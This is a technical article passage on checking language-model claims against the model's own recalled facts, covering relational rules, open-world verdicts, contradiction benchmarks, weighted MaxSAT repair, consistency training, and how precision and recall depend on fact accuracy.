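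Orders such as "before" and "north of" are transitive: if A is before B, and B is before C, then A is before C. They also run one way only, so A and B can't each be before the other. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, by Lin and colleagues, shows what happens with compass directions that combine two orders. If A is northeast of B, and B is northwest of C, then A is north of C, but it may lie to the east or the west. A program should therefore store "northeast" as two statements, "north of" and "east of", and chain each one separately. ("East of" is an order only within a region, because anyone who keeps going east comes back to the start.)

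Events that last for some time need more relations. Allen's interval algebra has 13, including "before", "overlaps" and "meets" (one event ends exactly when the next begins). It includes a table of what each pair of relations implies.

Kinship rules combine family relations. For example, a father's father is a grandfather, and a mother's sister is an aunt. Some combinations can have more than one result. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) points out that the child of one's parent may be a sibling rather than oneself. A rule that turns "child of my parent" into "my sibling" must therefore exclude the person it started from. Other useful rules are that nobody is their own ancestor and that a grandmother is female. Lin and colleagues report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made one member of a family tree both a great-grandfather and a grandmother. A program without a rule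 about gender would miss this contradiction.

### Supported, contradicted or undecided

Using only two verdicts and rejecting every claim missing from the closure is sound only under the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement not in the database as false. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) explains that this assumption suits a company's list of its own employees. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement is merely unknown. The paper's example is a small database in which Marie Curie is a citizen of Poland. Asked whether she was an Australian citizen, a closed-world system returns "no" and an open-world system returns "unknown". The "no" is correct for Australia, but the closed-world system would give the same answer for France and Russia, whose citizenship she also held.

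A fact set collected from a model has many gaps, so the check has to use the open-world assumption. Absence from the closure alone leaves a claim "undecided". To reject a claim, the program must show that it contradicts the closure. Suppose the fact set includes the facts that Turing was born in London, studied at Cambridge and took his doctorate at Princeton in 1938. It also includes the facts that Princeton is in the United States and dates from 1746, and that Turing's supervisor, Alonzo Church, is a person.

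| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing took his doctorate in the United States | Supported | It follows from two facts |
| The university where Turing took his doctorate is in the United Kingdom | Contradicted | A university is in only one country |
| Turing was born in Manchester | Contradicted | A person has only one birthplace |
| Turing took his doctorate before Princeton existed | Contradicted | 1746 is before 1938, and an order runs one way |
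| Turing took his doctorate at Alonzo Church | Contradicted | Nothing is both a person and a university |
| Turing studied at Göttingen | Undecided | A person can study at several universities |

"Turing studied at Cambridge" does not conflict with "Turing studied at Princeton" either, because a person can study at both, as Turing did. If the program also has the rule that taking a doctorate at a university includes studying there, the Princeton claim becomes supported.

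Contradictions therefore come from functional relations, from orders, and from classes that exclude each other. Whether a relation is functional is partly a matter of degree. Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases*, measure it with a ratio:

functionality = subjects with at least one value / subject–value pairs

Place of birth scores 1. Citizenship scores close to 1, since most people have only one. For example, a thousand people with a total of 1,050 citizenships would give 0.95. A program that treats citizenship as functional will catch many errors, but it will also reject Curie's French citizenship. Doctorates raise the same problem, since a few people have two. The Turing check avoids this by asking the model for every university that awarded him a doctorate. It is generally safer to reject a claim only when the functionality is 1,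 and to send it for review when it is slightly lower.

Some relations allow more than one value, but only a fixed number. A person has two biological parents, so if a third is listed, something is wrong. The program can also reject additions to a list known to be complete, such as when a fact set gives the number of winners of a prize and names exactly that many people. Without such a count, the program shouldn't assume that a list is complete just because it isn't empty. Galárraga and colleagues note that this assumption fails for children. If a database lists only one of Barack Obama's two children, a program that makes the assumption would conclude that the other isn't his.

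A claim with several parts needs a rule for combining verdicts. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) uses one that fits here, although it checks claims against a source text and not against the model's own facts. A claim is supported if all its parts are, contradicted if at least one part is, and neutral otherwise. Adding the distinction between "contradicted" and "neutral" to a prompt that already split claims into parts raised average accuracy on three datasets from 73.3% to 75.0%, though accuracy fell by a point on one of them. The paper ultimately treats both verdicts as "not supported", which is reasonable when the source ought to contain everything in the claim. Doing the same with a model's incomplete facts would flag every claim that those facts don't fully cover.

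### False alarms when every fact is true

A false fact can make the check reject a true claim, as "Cambridge" did, but the check can also reject a true claim when all the facts are true. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which sets out how to judge whether a model's answer contradicts itself, counts two statements as a hard contradiction only if they concern the same object under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same convention of measurement. Most false alarms of this kind come from comparing statements that differ in one of these respects.

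| Cause | True facts | True claim that the check flags |
|---|---|---|
| Two names for one thing | Turing took his doctorate at Princeton; Princeton is in the United States | Turing took his doctorate in the USA |
| One name for two people | Alexandre Dumas wrote *La Dame aux Camélias*; Alexandre Dumas was born in 1802 | The author of *La Dame aux Camélias* was born in 1824 |
| Different dates | Schweitzer took his doctorate at Strasbourg; Strasbourg is in France | Schweitzer took his doctorate in Germany |
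| Different levels of detail | Turing was born in London | Turing was born in Maida Vale |
| A rule with exceptions | Anna is married to Paul; Anna lives in Paris | Paul lives in Lyon |

When one thing has two names, such as "United States" and "USA", the program counts them as two values of a relation that allows only one. The fix is to merge names before testing claims, and to treat two values of a functional relation as a contradiction only when there is reason to think the names refer to different things. For people, Hu and colleagues compared only entries with the same date of birth, and merged two entries if the names were close in meaning and at least 30% of the facts were identical. This can merge "John F. Kennedy" with "John Fitzgerald Kennedy". They did not do this for other kinds of entity, and the river Elbe stayed in their set under five names.

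One name can have several meanings. Two writers were called Alexandre Dumas: the father, born in 1802, and the son, born in 1824, who wrote *La Dame aux Camélias*. Storing the year of birth as part of each name tells them apart. Often the relation also shows which meaning is right. For example, "apple" can be a fruit or a company, but only a company has a founding year. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) tested models on 49 ambiguous names, including "apple", and separated knowing both meanings from choosing the right one for a given question. A checker depends on that choice. Ghosh and colleagues found more than 4,000 family facts in GPTKB v1.5 that link fictional characters to real people.

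Strasbourg is in France now, but it was in Germany when Schweitzer studied there. Because "is in country" is functional only at a given moment, the program should join two facts, or treat them as contradictory, only if they hold for the same year. If a fact has no year and the answer could have changed, the program should return "undecided" until someone asks the model for the date.

If one fact gives a person's birthplace as Maida Vale and another gives it as London, both can be correct, because Maida Vale is a district of London. Before treating two places as rival values, the program should check whether one lies within the other, which requires facts about which places contain which. It should also allow a tolerance when comparing numbers. Hu and colleagues' set gives the Elbe's length as 1,094 km three times and 1,091 km twice, and this 0.3% difference is no reason to reject either figure.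 The program should also compare only values of the same type, since the relation "children" in GPTKB v1.5 sometimes has a name as its value and sometimes a number.

**Exceptions.** Galárraga and colleagues use the rule that married people live in the same city to illustrate rules that a program can learn from data. The rule often holds, but not always, so it comes with a confidence value. *BeliefBank* (2021), a system that stores a model's beliefs and checks them against each other, gives each rule a penalty for breaking it, such as 0.8 for a dog without a tail. If the program lists the facts and rules behind each conclusion, it can send a claim for review when the conflict depends on a rule that has exceptions.

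If the exceptions can be stated in advance, the rule itself can include them. *LOGicalThought* (2025) has a language model write facts and rules for a logic program that handles defeasible rules, which apply unless an exception does. A script corrects the syntax, and the system discards any line that still doesn't run. If a discarded line stated an exception, a checker built this way would apply the general rule where it shouldn't.

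A rule can also be wrong. If event A meets B, and B meets C, then A comes before C, with B in between. The human annotations in Sakhawat and colleagues' narratives record A as meeting C in 640 such cases, across 32 of the 360 texts, as if "meets" were transitive. A checker with that rule would flag the correct answer, "before", every time, so it is worth testing each rule on cases with known answers before using it to reject claims.

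### How often models break a simple order

In 2025, Lin and colleagues applied this kind of check on a larger scale to measure how often models contradicted themselves on simple relations. They used sets of 20 artworks, 20 historical figures, 20 more recent figures, 20 US cities and 51 US states (presumably including Washington, D.C.). For every ordered pair in a set, they asked the model which came first or, for places, what direction one lay from the other. That takes 380 questions for 20 objects and 2,550 for 51. They also built a family tree of 11 people and a fictional map.

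Each answer becomes an arrow between two objects, pointing from the earlier to the later or along one axis of the map. If the answers are consistent, all the objects fit into one line with every arrow pointing forward. A cycle, such as A before B, B before C and C before A, is a contradiction. The inconsistency score estimates the smallest number of arrows whose reversal would remove all the cycles. Finding the exact number is computationally very hard, so Lin and colleagues rank the objects by how many arrows point to them and count the arrows that run against this ranking, which gives an upper bound.

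The score is the number of answers that run the wrong way divided by the number of pairs. Since each pair gives two answers, a score of 100% means that half of all answers run the wrong way. A model that guessed at random would score a little below 100%. GPT-4o scored 4.2% on artworks, which means 8 of its 380 answers ran the wrong way.

| Model (2025 or earlier) | Artworks | Historical figures | Recent figures | Cities (east–west / north–south) | States (east–west / north–south) |
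|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0% / 0% | 0.9% / 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0% / 1.1% | 0.4% / 0.9% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.5% / 1.1% | 0.7% / 1.8% |
| o1-mini | 21.9% | 36.8% | 14.5% | 4.7% / 3.7% | 2.3% / 2.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 82.2% / 25.5% | 88.2% / 24.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 74.8% / 75.1% | 79.5% / 79.0% |

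None of the 12 models tested was consistent on every set. The better ones did worst on the historical figures, whose dates are harder to recall. Some contradictions arose because a model gave different dates for the same event in different questions. Others were arithmetic errors. Many models made mistakes when comparing negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°, which helps explain why Llama 3 8B did so much worse from east to west than from north to south.

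To test the score, Lin and colleagues placed the objects along a line by a different method, shifting them step by step until their positions fit the answers as well as possible. The scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.98, so the choice of method doesn't seem to matter much.

They also trained two small models on the dates and coordinates. The share of artworks that Llama 3 8B dated correctly rose from 15% to 80%, but its inconsistency score on artworks fell by only about one point, so learning the individual dates did not make the model compare them reliably.

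In a related test, Sakhawat and colleagues had models from 2026 read a narrative and fill in a table of how each pair of events relates in time. They measured the share of answers that contradicted what two of the model's other answers implied: 0.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 11.0% for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, 12.0% for GPT-6-Luna and 21.3% for Qwen3.7-Flash. These models were reading a text, not recalling facts, so the figures may not apply to a check on memory.

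Their results also show that consistent answers can still be wrong. DeepSeek's answers hardly ever contradicted one another, yet they disagreed with the human annotations 24.7% of the time. When its answer for two events some sentences apart was wrong or missing, the right answer could be derived from two of its correct answers in only 4.4% of cases. The errors were clustered, so the correct answers needed to expose them were usually missing too.

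### Why a program should do the joining

One could instead put the facts in a prompt and ask a model whether the claim fits them. This often works on small problems. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) gave 11 open models two facts about three people or things and asked about a relation that follows from them. The larger models answered reliably in most settings, including family trees and orderings.

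Models make more errors when they have to combine a longer chain of facts. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o the coordinates of the 20 places on the fictional map, it made no mistakes. When they gave it the distance and direction from each place to the next, which also determines the map, it got about 72% of the relations wrong. DeepSeek-R1 got about 26% wrong, and o4-mini at most 3%. From ten facts that determine the whole family tree, GPT-4o got 14% of the relations wrong, DeepSeek-R1 10% and o4-mini 2%. Wording also affects accuracy. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026), four models answered questions about the same family relations more accurately when the questions used ordinary words than when they used invented words with definitions. A program with the right rules makes none of these errors.

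The checker also has to notice a contradiction when there is one. Lin and colleagues gave models contradictory directions between places, and told them that they could answer that the information was inconsistent. These are the shares of 380 cases in which the models noticed:

| Model (2025 or earlier) | Contradictions noticed |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.95% |
| o1-mini | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% |
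| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9% |

GPT-4o did better in *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025), where it correctly stopped at a contradiction in 56% of 800 questions. When it failed, it often pointed out the contradiction but continued anyway. For example, given "A implies B", "A" and "not B", it often noted the inconsistency and then concluded that B must be true.

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) found the same weakness in newer open models that run on a single graphics card. All seven models trained to give short direct answers followed a 128-step chain without a mistake. When one premise contradicted a step in the middle of a five-step chain, their scores dropped to practically zero, and the best of the nine reasoning models reached 72.5%. The correct answer was "Indeterminate", but the prompt didn't tell the models to use it for conflicting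 premises, so they may have failed partly because they misunderstood the options.

Islam and colleagues did not test the strongest models, and o4-mini's result suggests that good reasoning models now detect nearly all simple conflicts of this kind. Even so, a program can do the same check with very little computation, give the same result every time, and return the exact facts behind it. A language model is still useful for the parts that require understanding language, such as turning a claim into a subject, relation and value, or deciding whether "America" means the United States.

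## Repairing a fact set that contradicts itself

In the records for Turing's doctorate, the model answered "Princeton" nine times out of ten and "Cambridge" once. If the fact set includes both answers and the fact that Turing took only one doctorate, it contradicts itself before anyone tests a claim. The closure places his doctorate in both the United States and the United Kingdom. For each country, the program finds reasons both to support and to reject the claim that he took his doctorate there, so it stops.

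In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a fact set contains both "Turing took his doctorate in the United States" and its denial. The first fact implies that either Turing took his doctorate in the United States or he was born in Manchester. The denial rules out the first option, so Turing was born in Manchester. The same steps prove any other statement and its denial, so checking claims against a closure built this way would reject all of them.

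The program's loop doesn't take these steps, but its conclusions about where Turing earned his doctorate are useless until someone decides which of the conflicting facts to drop.

### Finding the statements in conflict

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) looks for minimal conflicting sets, which are groups of statements that can't all be true but become consistent if any one is removed. Given that a university is in only one country, the two Princeton facts and the claim "the United Kingdom" form such a group. Any two of the three are compatible, so comparing statements in pairs doesn't reveal the conflict. The paper proves that much larger sets can also be inconsistent even when every pair is compatible.

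A repair has to remove at least one statement from every minimal conflicting set. Removing as few as possible is computationally hard in general, so QXR, a system by He and colleagues, uses an approximate method. It asks a language model whether a group of claims is consistent, and keeps dividing an inconsistent group until it has isolated the conflict. QXR preserved substantially more valid claims than asking the model to judge the whole set at once. A checker with explicit rules can skip this search because its closure already lists the facts behind each conclusion.

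For Turing, removing any one of the three statements restores consistency, so the number of removals doesn't settle which one should go.

### Three policies

The most cautious policy is to discard every fact in the conflict. If the program drops both "Princeton" and "Cambridge", it can no longer decide the claim about the country. This avoids a wrong verdict but misses an error the check could have caught. When the conflict involves a longer chain of facts, this policy also discards correct ones such as "Princeton is in the United States", which the program may need to check claims about other people's doctorates.

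Another policy is to always rank atomic facts above composed claims. The check has done this so far by counting any conflict with the closure against the claim. This policy doesn't cover conflicts between two atomic facts, so the checker has to resolve those before it tests any claims.

Other systems use different rankings. *SymboUQ* (2026), a method for spatial reasoning, keeps all the facts in a scene description and gives up only statements the model generated. When a new claim causes a conflict, the method counts how many earlier generated statements, up to three, would have to be removed to keep the claim without contradiction, and uses the count as one sign of uncertainty.

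*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) ranks answers by age. A model reads a set of premises and answers several related questions. After each answer, a program tests whether all the answers so far can be true together. If they can't, the program tries to change or weaken the newest answer before any older one. The share of question sets with consistent answers rose from 56% to 94%, while accuracy on individual questions hardly changed. This ranking would make the result depend on the order of the questions if it were used on facts recalled from memory. If the model answered "the United Kingdom" first, the program would keep that answer and try to change "Princeton".

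The third policy is to assign a weight to every fact and claim, then drop the set of statements with the lowest total weight.

### Weighted MaxSAT on the Turing example

The usual method for this is weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability). A program called a solver marks each statement true or false so that the marks obey the rules, and it pays a penalty whenever it overrides one of the model's answers:

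total cost = sum of the weights of the overridden answers

The solver then picks the marks with the lowest penalty. Rules can have weights too, which lets the solver break a rule that has exceptions. In the Turing example, the rules are strict, and the made-up weights are 0.6 for "doctorate from Princeton", 0.99 for "Princeton is in the United States" and 0.7 for the claim "the United Kingdom". The solver must reject at least one of these three.

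| Statement given up | Cost |
|---|---|
| Doctorate from Princeton (true) | 0.60 |
| The United Kingdom (false) | 0.70 |
| Princeton is in the United States (true) | 0.99 |

Dropping two statements carries a penalty of at least 1.30, so the solver drops the true fact about Princeton and keeps the false claim. The repaired set is consistent but worse than before, because the contradiction that would have exposed the error is gone and "the United Kingdom" can now support further false conclusions about Turing.

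If facts outrank claims, the solver can't override either Princeton fact, so it correctly rejects "the United Kingdom", which has weight 0.7. But the same policy fails when an atomic fact is false. For example, if the model gives "Cambridge" with weight 0.6 and "Cambridge is in the United Kingdom" with 0.99, the solver rejects the true claim "the United States", which has weight 0.7.

| Policy | Princeton (true) against "the United Kingdom" (false) | Cambridge (false) against "the United States" (true) |
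|---|---|---|
| Discard the whole conflict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Facts outrank claims | Rejects the false claim | Rejects the true claim |
| Give up the lowest weight | Keeps the false claim | Keeps the true claim |

Which policy makes fewer mistakes depends on how often the atomic fact is true when it conflicts with the composed claim. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, ranking facts first would have worked well on arithmetic but little better than chance on geography.

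Weighing has two further problems. One is that the solver returns only the most probable combination of true and false statements, which can be misleading about the claim. Suppose the weights are independent probabilities. Before the rules are applied, the combination the solver chose has a probability of 0.4 × 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.28. The combination that rejects only the claim has a probability of 0.6 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.18, and the one that rejects both "Princeton" and "the United Kingdom" has a probability of about 0.12. Across all the combinations that the rules allow, the claim has a 49% chance of being true, so it is slightly more likely to be false even though the solver's combination accepts it.

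The other problem is double counting. Suppose the model also lists Turing when asked who took a doctorate at Princeton, with a weight of 0.3. Giving up Princeton now means overriding two answers with a combined weight of 0.9, so the solver rejects the claim instead. That is right if the second answer is separate evidence, but if both answers come from the same memory, the solver has counted the same evidence twice. It would do the same with two such answers supporting Cambridge.

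### Systems that weigh a model's answers

Researchers built several systems of this kind between 2021 and 2024. The models they used are now far out of date, but the results still show when making answers consistent also makes them more accurate.

*BeliefBank* asked a small question-answering model called Macaw yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants. It also used 2,612 hand-checked rules, such as that nothing is both a bird and a fish. The penalty for changing an answer was the model's confidence in that answer multiplied by a scaling factor. When Macaw's answers included both that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate, the solver rejected "vertebrate", because rejecting "plant" would have clashed with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree.

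Writing such rules by hand takes a lot of work. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, a system that predicts them with a second model, trained to classify whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In one example, the most likely answer to both "What is the capital of Afghanistan?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?" was Tbilisi. The second model detected the conflict, and the solver changed the first answer to Kabul. But ConCoRD only compares sentences in pairs, so it would detect that "Princeton" conflicts with "the United Kingdom" only if the second model already contained the fact of where Princeton is. The check would then rely on an outside source.

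In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3's own explanations as evidence. They asked it to explain why a statement was true and also why it was false, then did the same with the explanations. They kept only branches that ended in a statement on which the model was stable, meaning it accepted the statement and rejected its negation, or the reverse. A solver then weighed what remained.

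*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, which goes further. For each multiple-choice question, the model writes reasons for every option, reasons for those reasons, and negations of them all. It also rates how well each reason supports its conclusion, so the rules come from the model too. The model produced an average of over 350 statements per question.

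The table gives results before and after the repair. Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfy. F1 is a combined measure that falls when a system accepts false statements or rejects true ones.

| System | Test | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | Animals and plants | F1 69.3 → 85.8 | 72.5% → 96.0% |
| ConCoRD | Animals and plants | F1 83.1 → 91.4 | 83.5% → 92.0% |
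| Maieutic prompting | Com2Sense | 58.1% → 72.5% | |
| | CSQA 2.0 | 54.1% → 69.5% | |
| | CREAK | 60.3% → 85.2% | |
| REFLEX | EntailmentBank | 79.4% → 79.9% | 87.0% → 96.1% |
| | OBQA | 74.0% → 75.0% | 88.2% → 95.9% |
| | QuaRTz | 80.2% → 80.0% | 85.7% → 96.6% |

Accuracy rose with the first three systems. With REFLEX, only consistency did.

This is partly because the test in *BeliefBank* favoured this kind of repair. The raw model accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules about which categories exclude each other are good at catching such errors. The researchers also labelled only some of the statements by hand and derived the other labels from the same rules, so any change that made the answers obey the rules was likely to bring them closer to the answer key. REFLEX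 did not have this advantage, because its rules came from the model and its answer keys from existing tests.

Mitchell and colleagues found that making a model more consistent can make it less accurate. When they replaced the guessed rules with the hand-checked ones, the consistency of the smaller of their two Macaw models rose from 92.0% to 93.4%, but its F1 fell from 91.4 to 86.2. They suggest that detecting rules and dropping the doubtful ones may work better than sticking rigidly to a fixed list.

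The mistakes these systems made resemble the Turing example. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed the answer because rats catch mice, have tails and share other features with cats. The rules linking these features to being a cat each gave only weak support, but together they outweighed a strong rule against it. REFLEX started with the correct belief that river deltas could not always provide fresh water. It also gave high confidence to two false beliefs: that a delta is a kind of water reservoir, and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. Together, these made the solver reverse the correct belief. In a sample of 50 wrong answers from REFLEX, about 30% involved false beliefs that the solver failed to correct, and about another 30% involved a missing rule.

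### When the weights are unreliable

All these systems treat the model's confidence as a fair measure of how likely a statement is to be true. In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead treat it as a noisy signal. They first used biographies generated by language models to measure how often true and false statements received each level of confidence.

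| Confidence | Share of true statements | Share of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 12% | 30% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 10% | 15% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 8% | 13% |
| 0.9 and above | 65% | 32% |

Nearly a third of the false statements received a confidence of at least 0.9. If true and false statements were equally common, a statement would be true about 67% of the time in that top group, 38% in the 0.7 to 0.9 group, and 40% in the 0.4 to 0.7 group. With confidence scores this unreliable, the difference between 0.6 for "Princeton" and 0.7 for "the United Kingdom" carries no useful information, yet it decided the worked example. When weights are this close, it is safer to return "undecided" than to resolve the conflict.

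Belief tree propagation, a method from Hou and colleagues, has the model build a tree of statements related to a claim. The model splits the claim into parts, writes premises for or against it, or proposes corrected versions. The method then computes the probability that the original claim is true from all the confidence scores and logical relations. It adds up the probabilities of the possible combinations of true and false statements, as in the 49% calculation, instead of picking the best combination.

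Belief tree propagation improved detection on some tests. With GPT-3.5, its AUROC was 0.79 on both a set of science answers and a set of more general claims, compared with 0.77 and 0.76 for the best other methods. SelfCheckGPT did better on the biographies, at 0.83 against 0.81. With the smaller Llama 3 8B, belief tree propagation was ahead on the general claims, tied on science and behind on the biographies. The method ranks claims by how suspect they are but doesn't correct the model's answers.

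On the science answers, the model's plain confidence gave an AUROC of 0.76. Using only the method's splitting step lowered this to 0.68, while using only corrected versions raised it to 0.77. Kale and Alfeo found that splitting helped their detectors, so its value seems to depend on how a detector combines the parts. Corrected versions probably help more because the model has to recall the fact again to produce them, as it would to answer an open question about where Turing took his doctorate.

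Hou and colleagues also ran maieutic prompting on their two sets of non-biographical claims. With GPT-3.5, the method's F1 for detecting false claims was 27 on the science claims and 35 on the general ones, compared with 42 and 54 for plain confidence. The large gains on true-or-false questions did not carry over to hallucination detection.

### Training a model to agree with itself

A developer can also resolve contradictions during training. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, have a model generate statements, then others that follow from or contradict them. The model rates how likely each statement is to be true, and a program picks the most probable consistent set. Training the model on that set makes it more likely to produce what follows from its own facts.

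With Llama 2 7B, this raised accuracy on CREAK, a set of claims about people, places and things, from 71.7% to 83.5% without any outside labels. Training only on the model's first statements and their ratings, without the statements derived from them, already gave 80.0%. Keeping the derived statements but skipping the consistency step gave 77.5%, so choosing a consistent set helped.

A second test used 250 pairs of similar claims, each with one true claim and one false claim. One pair consisted of the claims that the actress Zendaya was raised in the United States and that she was raised in Scotland.

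| Training | Both marked true | Both marked correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| First statements only | 20.4% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| With contradicting statements | 12.0% | 47.6% | 72.0% |
| With implied and contradicting statements | 19.2% | 49.6% | 73.0% |

Adding contradicting statements to the training reduced the share of pairs with both claims marked true from 20.4% to 12.0%, but accuracy did not improve. The model contradicted itself less because it rejected more claims, including true ones. Each pair contains one true claim, so marking both the same way gets exactly one right. We can therefore calculate from the accuracy that the share of pairs with both claims marked false rose from about 29% to 37%.

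Training can also resolve a contradiction by changing the correct answer instead of the false one. Suppose a model says that Turing got his PhD at Cambridge, but also that he got it in the United States. Training could correct the university to Princeton, or it could change the country to the United Kingdom. Either change makes the answers agree, but the second leaves both false, and the check can no longer detect the error. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simple version of their method improves the answer to a question under certain conditions, mainly that the model's related answers are usually correct and that a correct one makes the right answer sufficiently more likely. The proof doesn't apply where the model is usually wrong, and they acknowledge that the method may perpetuate hallucinations in some areas.

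Deductive closure training readily spreads the facts it starts from, whether they are true or false. In experiments with invented facts, the model received ten false statements at a time, marked as true, and then answered multi-hop questions that depended on them. Under 1% of its answers fitted the invented facts after ordinary training on the statements, compared with 42% after the best version of deductive closure training. This is useful for updating a model when the world changes. But if a new version of a model triggers fewer flags, it may be making fewer errors, or its errors may only be consistent with each other.

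### Whether a second path identifies the wrong fact

To decide which of two facts to drop, a program needs more evidence, and it can look for a second path between the same two entities. If the set lists Ann as both Mary's parent and Mary's sister, the second fact makes the first suspect. Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Less but Sufficient* on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between entities. Where no rules were available, their program learned from the graph which relations usually occur together.

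The program caught 83–100% of the contradictions inserted to test it. With written kinship rules and invented families, it caught at least 99.8% and raised false alarms in at most 0.8% of cases. But most of the inserted contradictions were designed to create a second path. In the small groups of facts the system selected to answer real questions, only 2.5% of the facts between named entities had a second path.

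The results were much worse on errors that were already in the database. Jwa and colleagues collected larger groups of facts around 25 confirmed errors and 905 facts that another database supported. Nearly all of these had a second path. The program flagged every error it could judge, but it also flagged 99.4% of the correct facts it could judge. The AUROC was 0.52, so its scores separated wrong facts from right ones barely better than chance. Language models had labeled which facts were errors, and relabeling them with GPT-5 changed the number of errors but not the conclusion.

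These were facts in a database, and the program used learned regularities where the Turing check uses strict rules, so a check on a model's own facts could do better. Another of their tests is closer to the Cambridge problem. They replaced the object of a fact that the answer depended on, then let the system select its facts as usual. The program detected two of the 1,132 such replacements in one set of questions. The false fact had become the only path to the answer, and nothing else in the selected facts contradicted it.

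## How precision and recall depend on the accuracy of the facts

How much damage false facts such as "Cambridge" do to the check depends on how common they are, and for questions with a single correct answer a short calculation gives the relation exactly. It needs three quantities:

- e, the base error rate, is the chance that the direct answer is wrong.
- c is the chance that the derived answer is right.
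- s is the chance that the two answers are the same when both are wrong.

Assume for now that the two answers go wrong independently. If the direct answer is false, the derived answer is right with probability c, and then the two must differ, so the check flags the claim. With probability 1 − c the derived answer is wrong too, and the check flags the claim only if the two wrong answers differ:

recall = r = c + (1 − c)(1 − s) = 1 − s(1 − c)

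If the direct answer is true, the check flags it whenever the derived answer is wrong, as when "Cambridge" counts against "the United States":

false-alarm rate = 1 − c

Of all direct answers, a share er is false and flagged, and a share (1 − e)(1 − c) is true and flagged. So:

precision = er / (er + (1 − e)(1 − c))

In a constructed example, a model answers 1,000 two-hop questions directly and gets 400 wrong. It gets each atomic fact right 90% of the time, so c is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Two wrong answers match half the time, so s is 0.5. The check then flags 362 of the 400 false answers and 114 of the 600 true ones. The table shows results for different fact accuracies and base error rates, with s kept at 0.5.

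| Constructed example, two hops | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Share of unflagged answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts 90% accurate, e = 0.4 | 0.905 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Facts 60% accurate, e = 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Facts 90% accurate, e = 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.99 |

When the facts are 60% accurate, the check is nearly worthless. Its precision is 0.41, compared with 0.40 for flagging claims at random.

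The low precision in the last row is more surprising, because the facts are as accurate as in the first row and the direct answers are much more accurate. Only 100 of the 1,000 direct answers are false. The check flags about 90 of them, but it also flags 171 of the 900 true ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged answers are true.

### The base error rate

A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by r/(1 − c). In the constructed examples, this factor is about 4.8 when the facts are 90% accurate and about 1.06 when they are 60% accurate. With a factor of 4.8, a flagged claim has a 76% chance of being false if 40% of all claims are false, but only a 35% chance if 10% are.

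Real base error rates vary at least as much as these. On Bamboogle, one of the multi-hop question sets that Madhwal and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 15% of its direct answers wrong and Qwen3-8B got about 88% wrong. Precision measured on one model or one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to precision on another.

We can also solve the formula for the accuracy the facts need to reach a given precision. In two more constructed examples, both with two hops and s = 0.5, a precision of 90% requires each fact to be right about 96.4% of the time if e is 0.4, and about 99.4% of the time if e is 0.1. So as models improve, the check needs more accurate facts to keep the same precision.

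### Longer chains

If a chain has k hops, and the model gets each fact right with probability p regardless of the others, then all of them are right with probability p^k. Small errors add up quickly, so at 95% per hop, a chain of five is right only 77% of the time. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) makes the same point about models that answer in one pass. Hops are rarely independent, though, because each question contains the answer to the one before. *PRISMA* (2026), which describes a system that searches for a passage at every hop, gives the general rule that the chance of success is the chance that the first hop succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given the first, and so on. This simplifies to p^k when all these chances equal p.

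It can also underestimate how often the derived answer is right. If a model says that Turing took his doctorate at Harvard, the fact is false, but the derived country is still right because Harvard is in the United States. Results from Gu and colleagues suggest that this is common in some tests. Without written reasoning, the three models with accuracy listed for each step missed 9–15% of the questions at each of the first three steps. When given the correct earlier answers, they got the last step wrong about 28% of the time. Multiplying the corresponding accuracies implies that the derived answer would be right about half the time. But when the models worked from their own earlier answers, they got the last step wrong only 33% of the time. Part of the difference must come from the format, since a model with a wrong intermediate answer can still pick the right one of four options. It is therefore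 better to measure c on whole chains than to calculate it from single facts.

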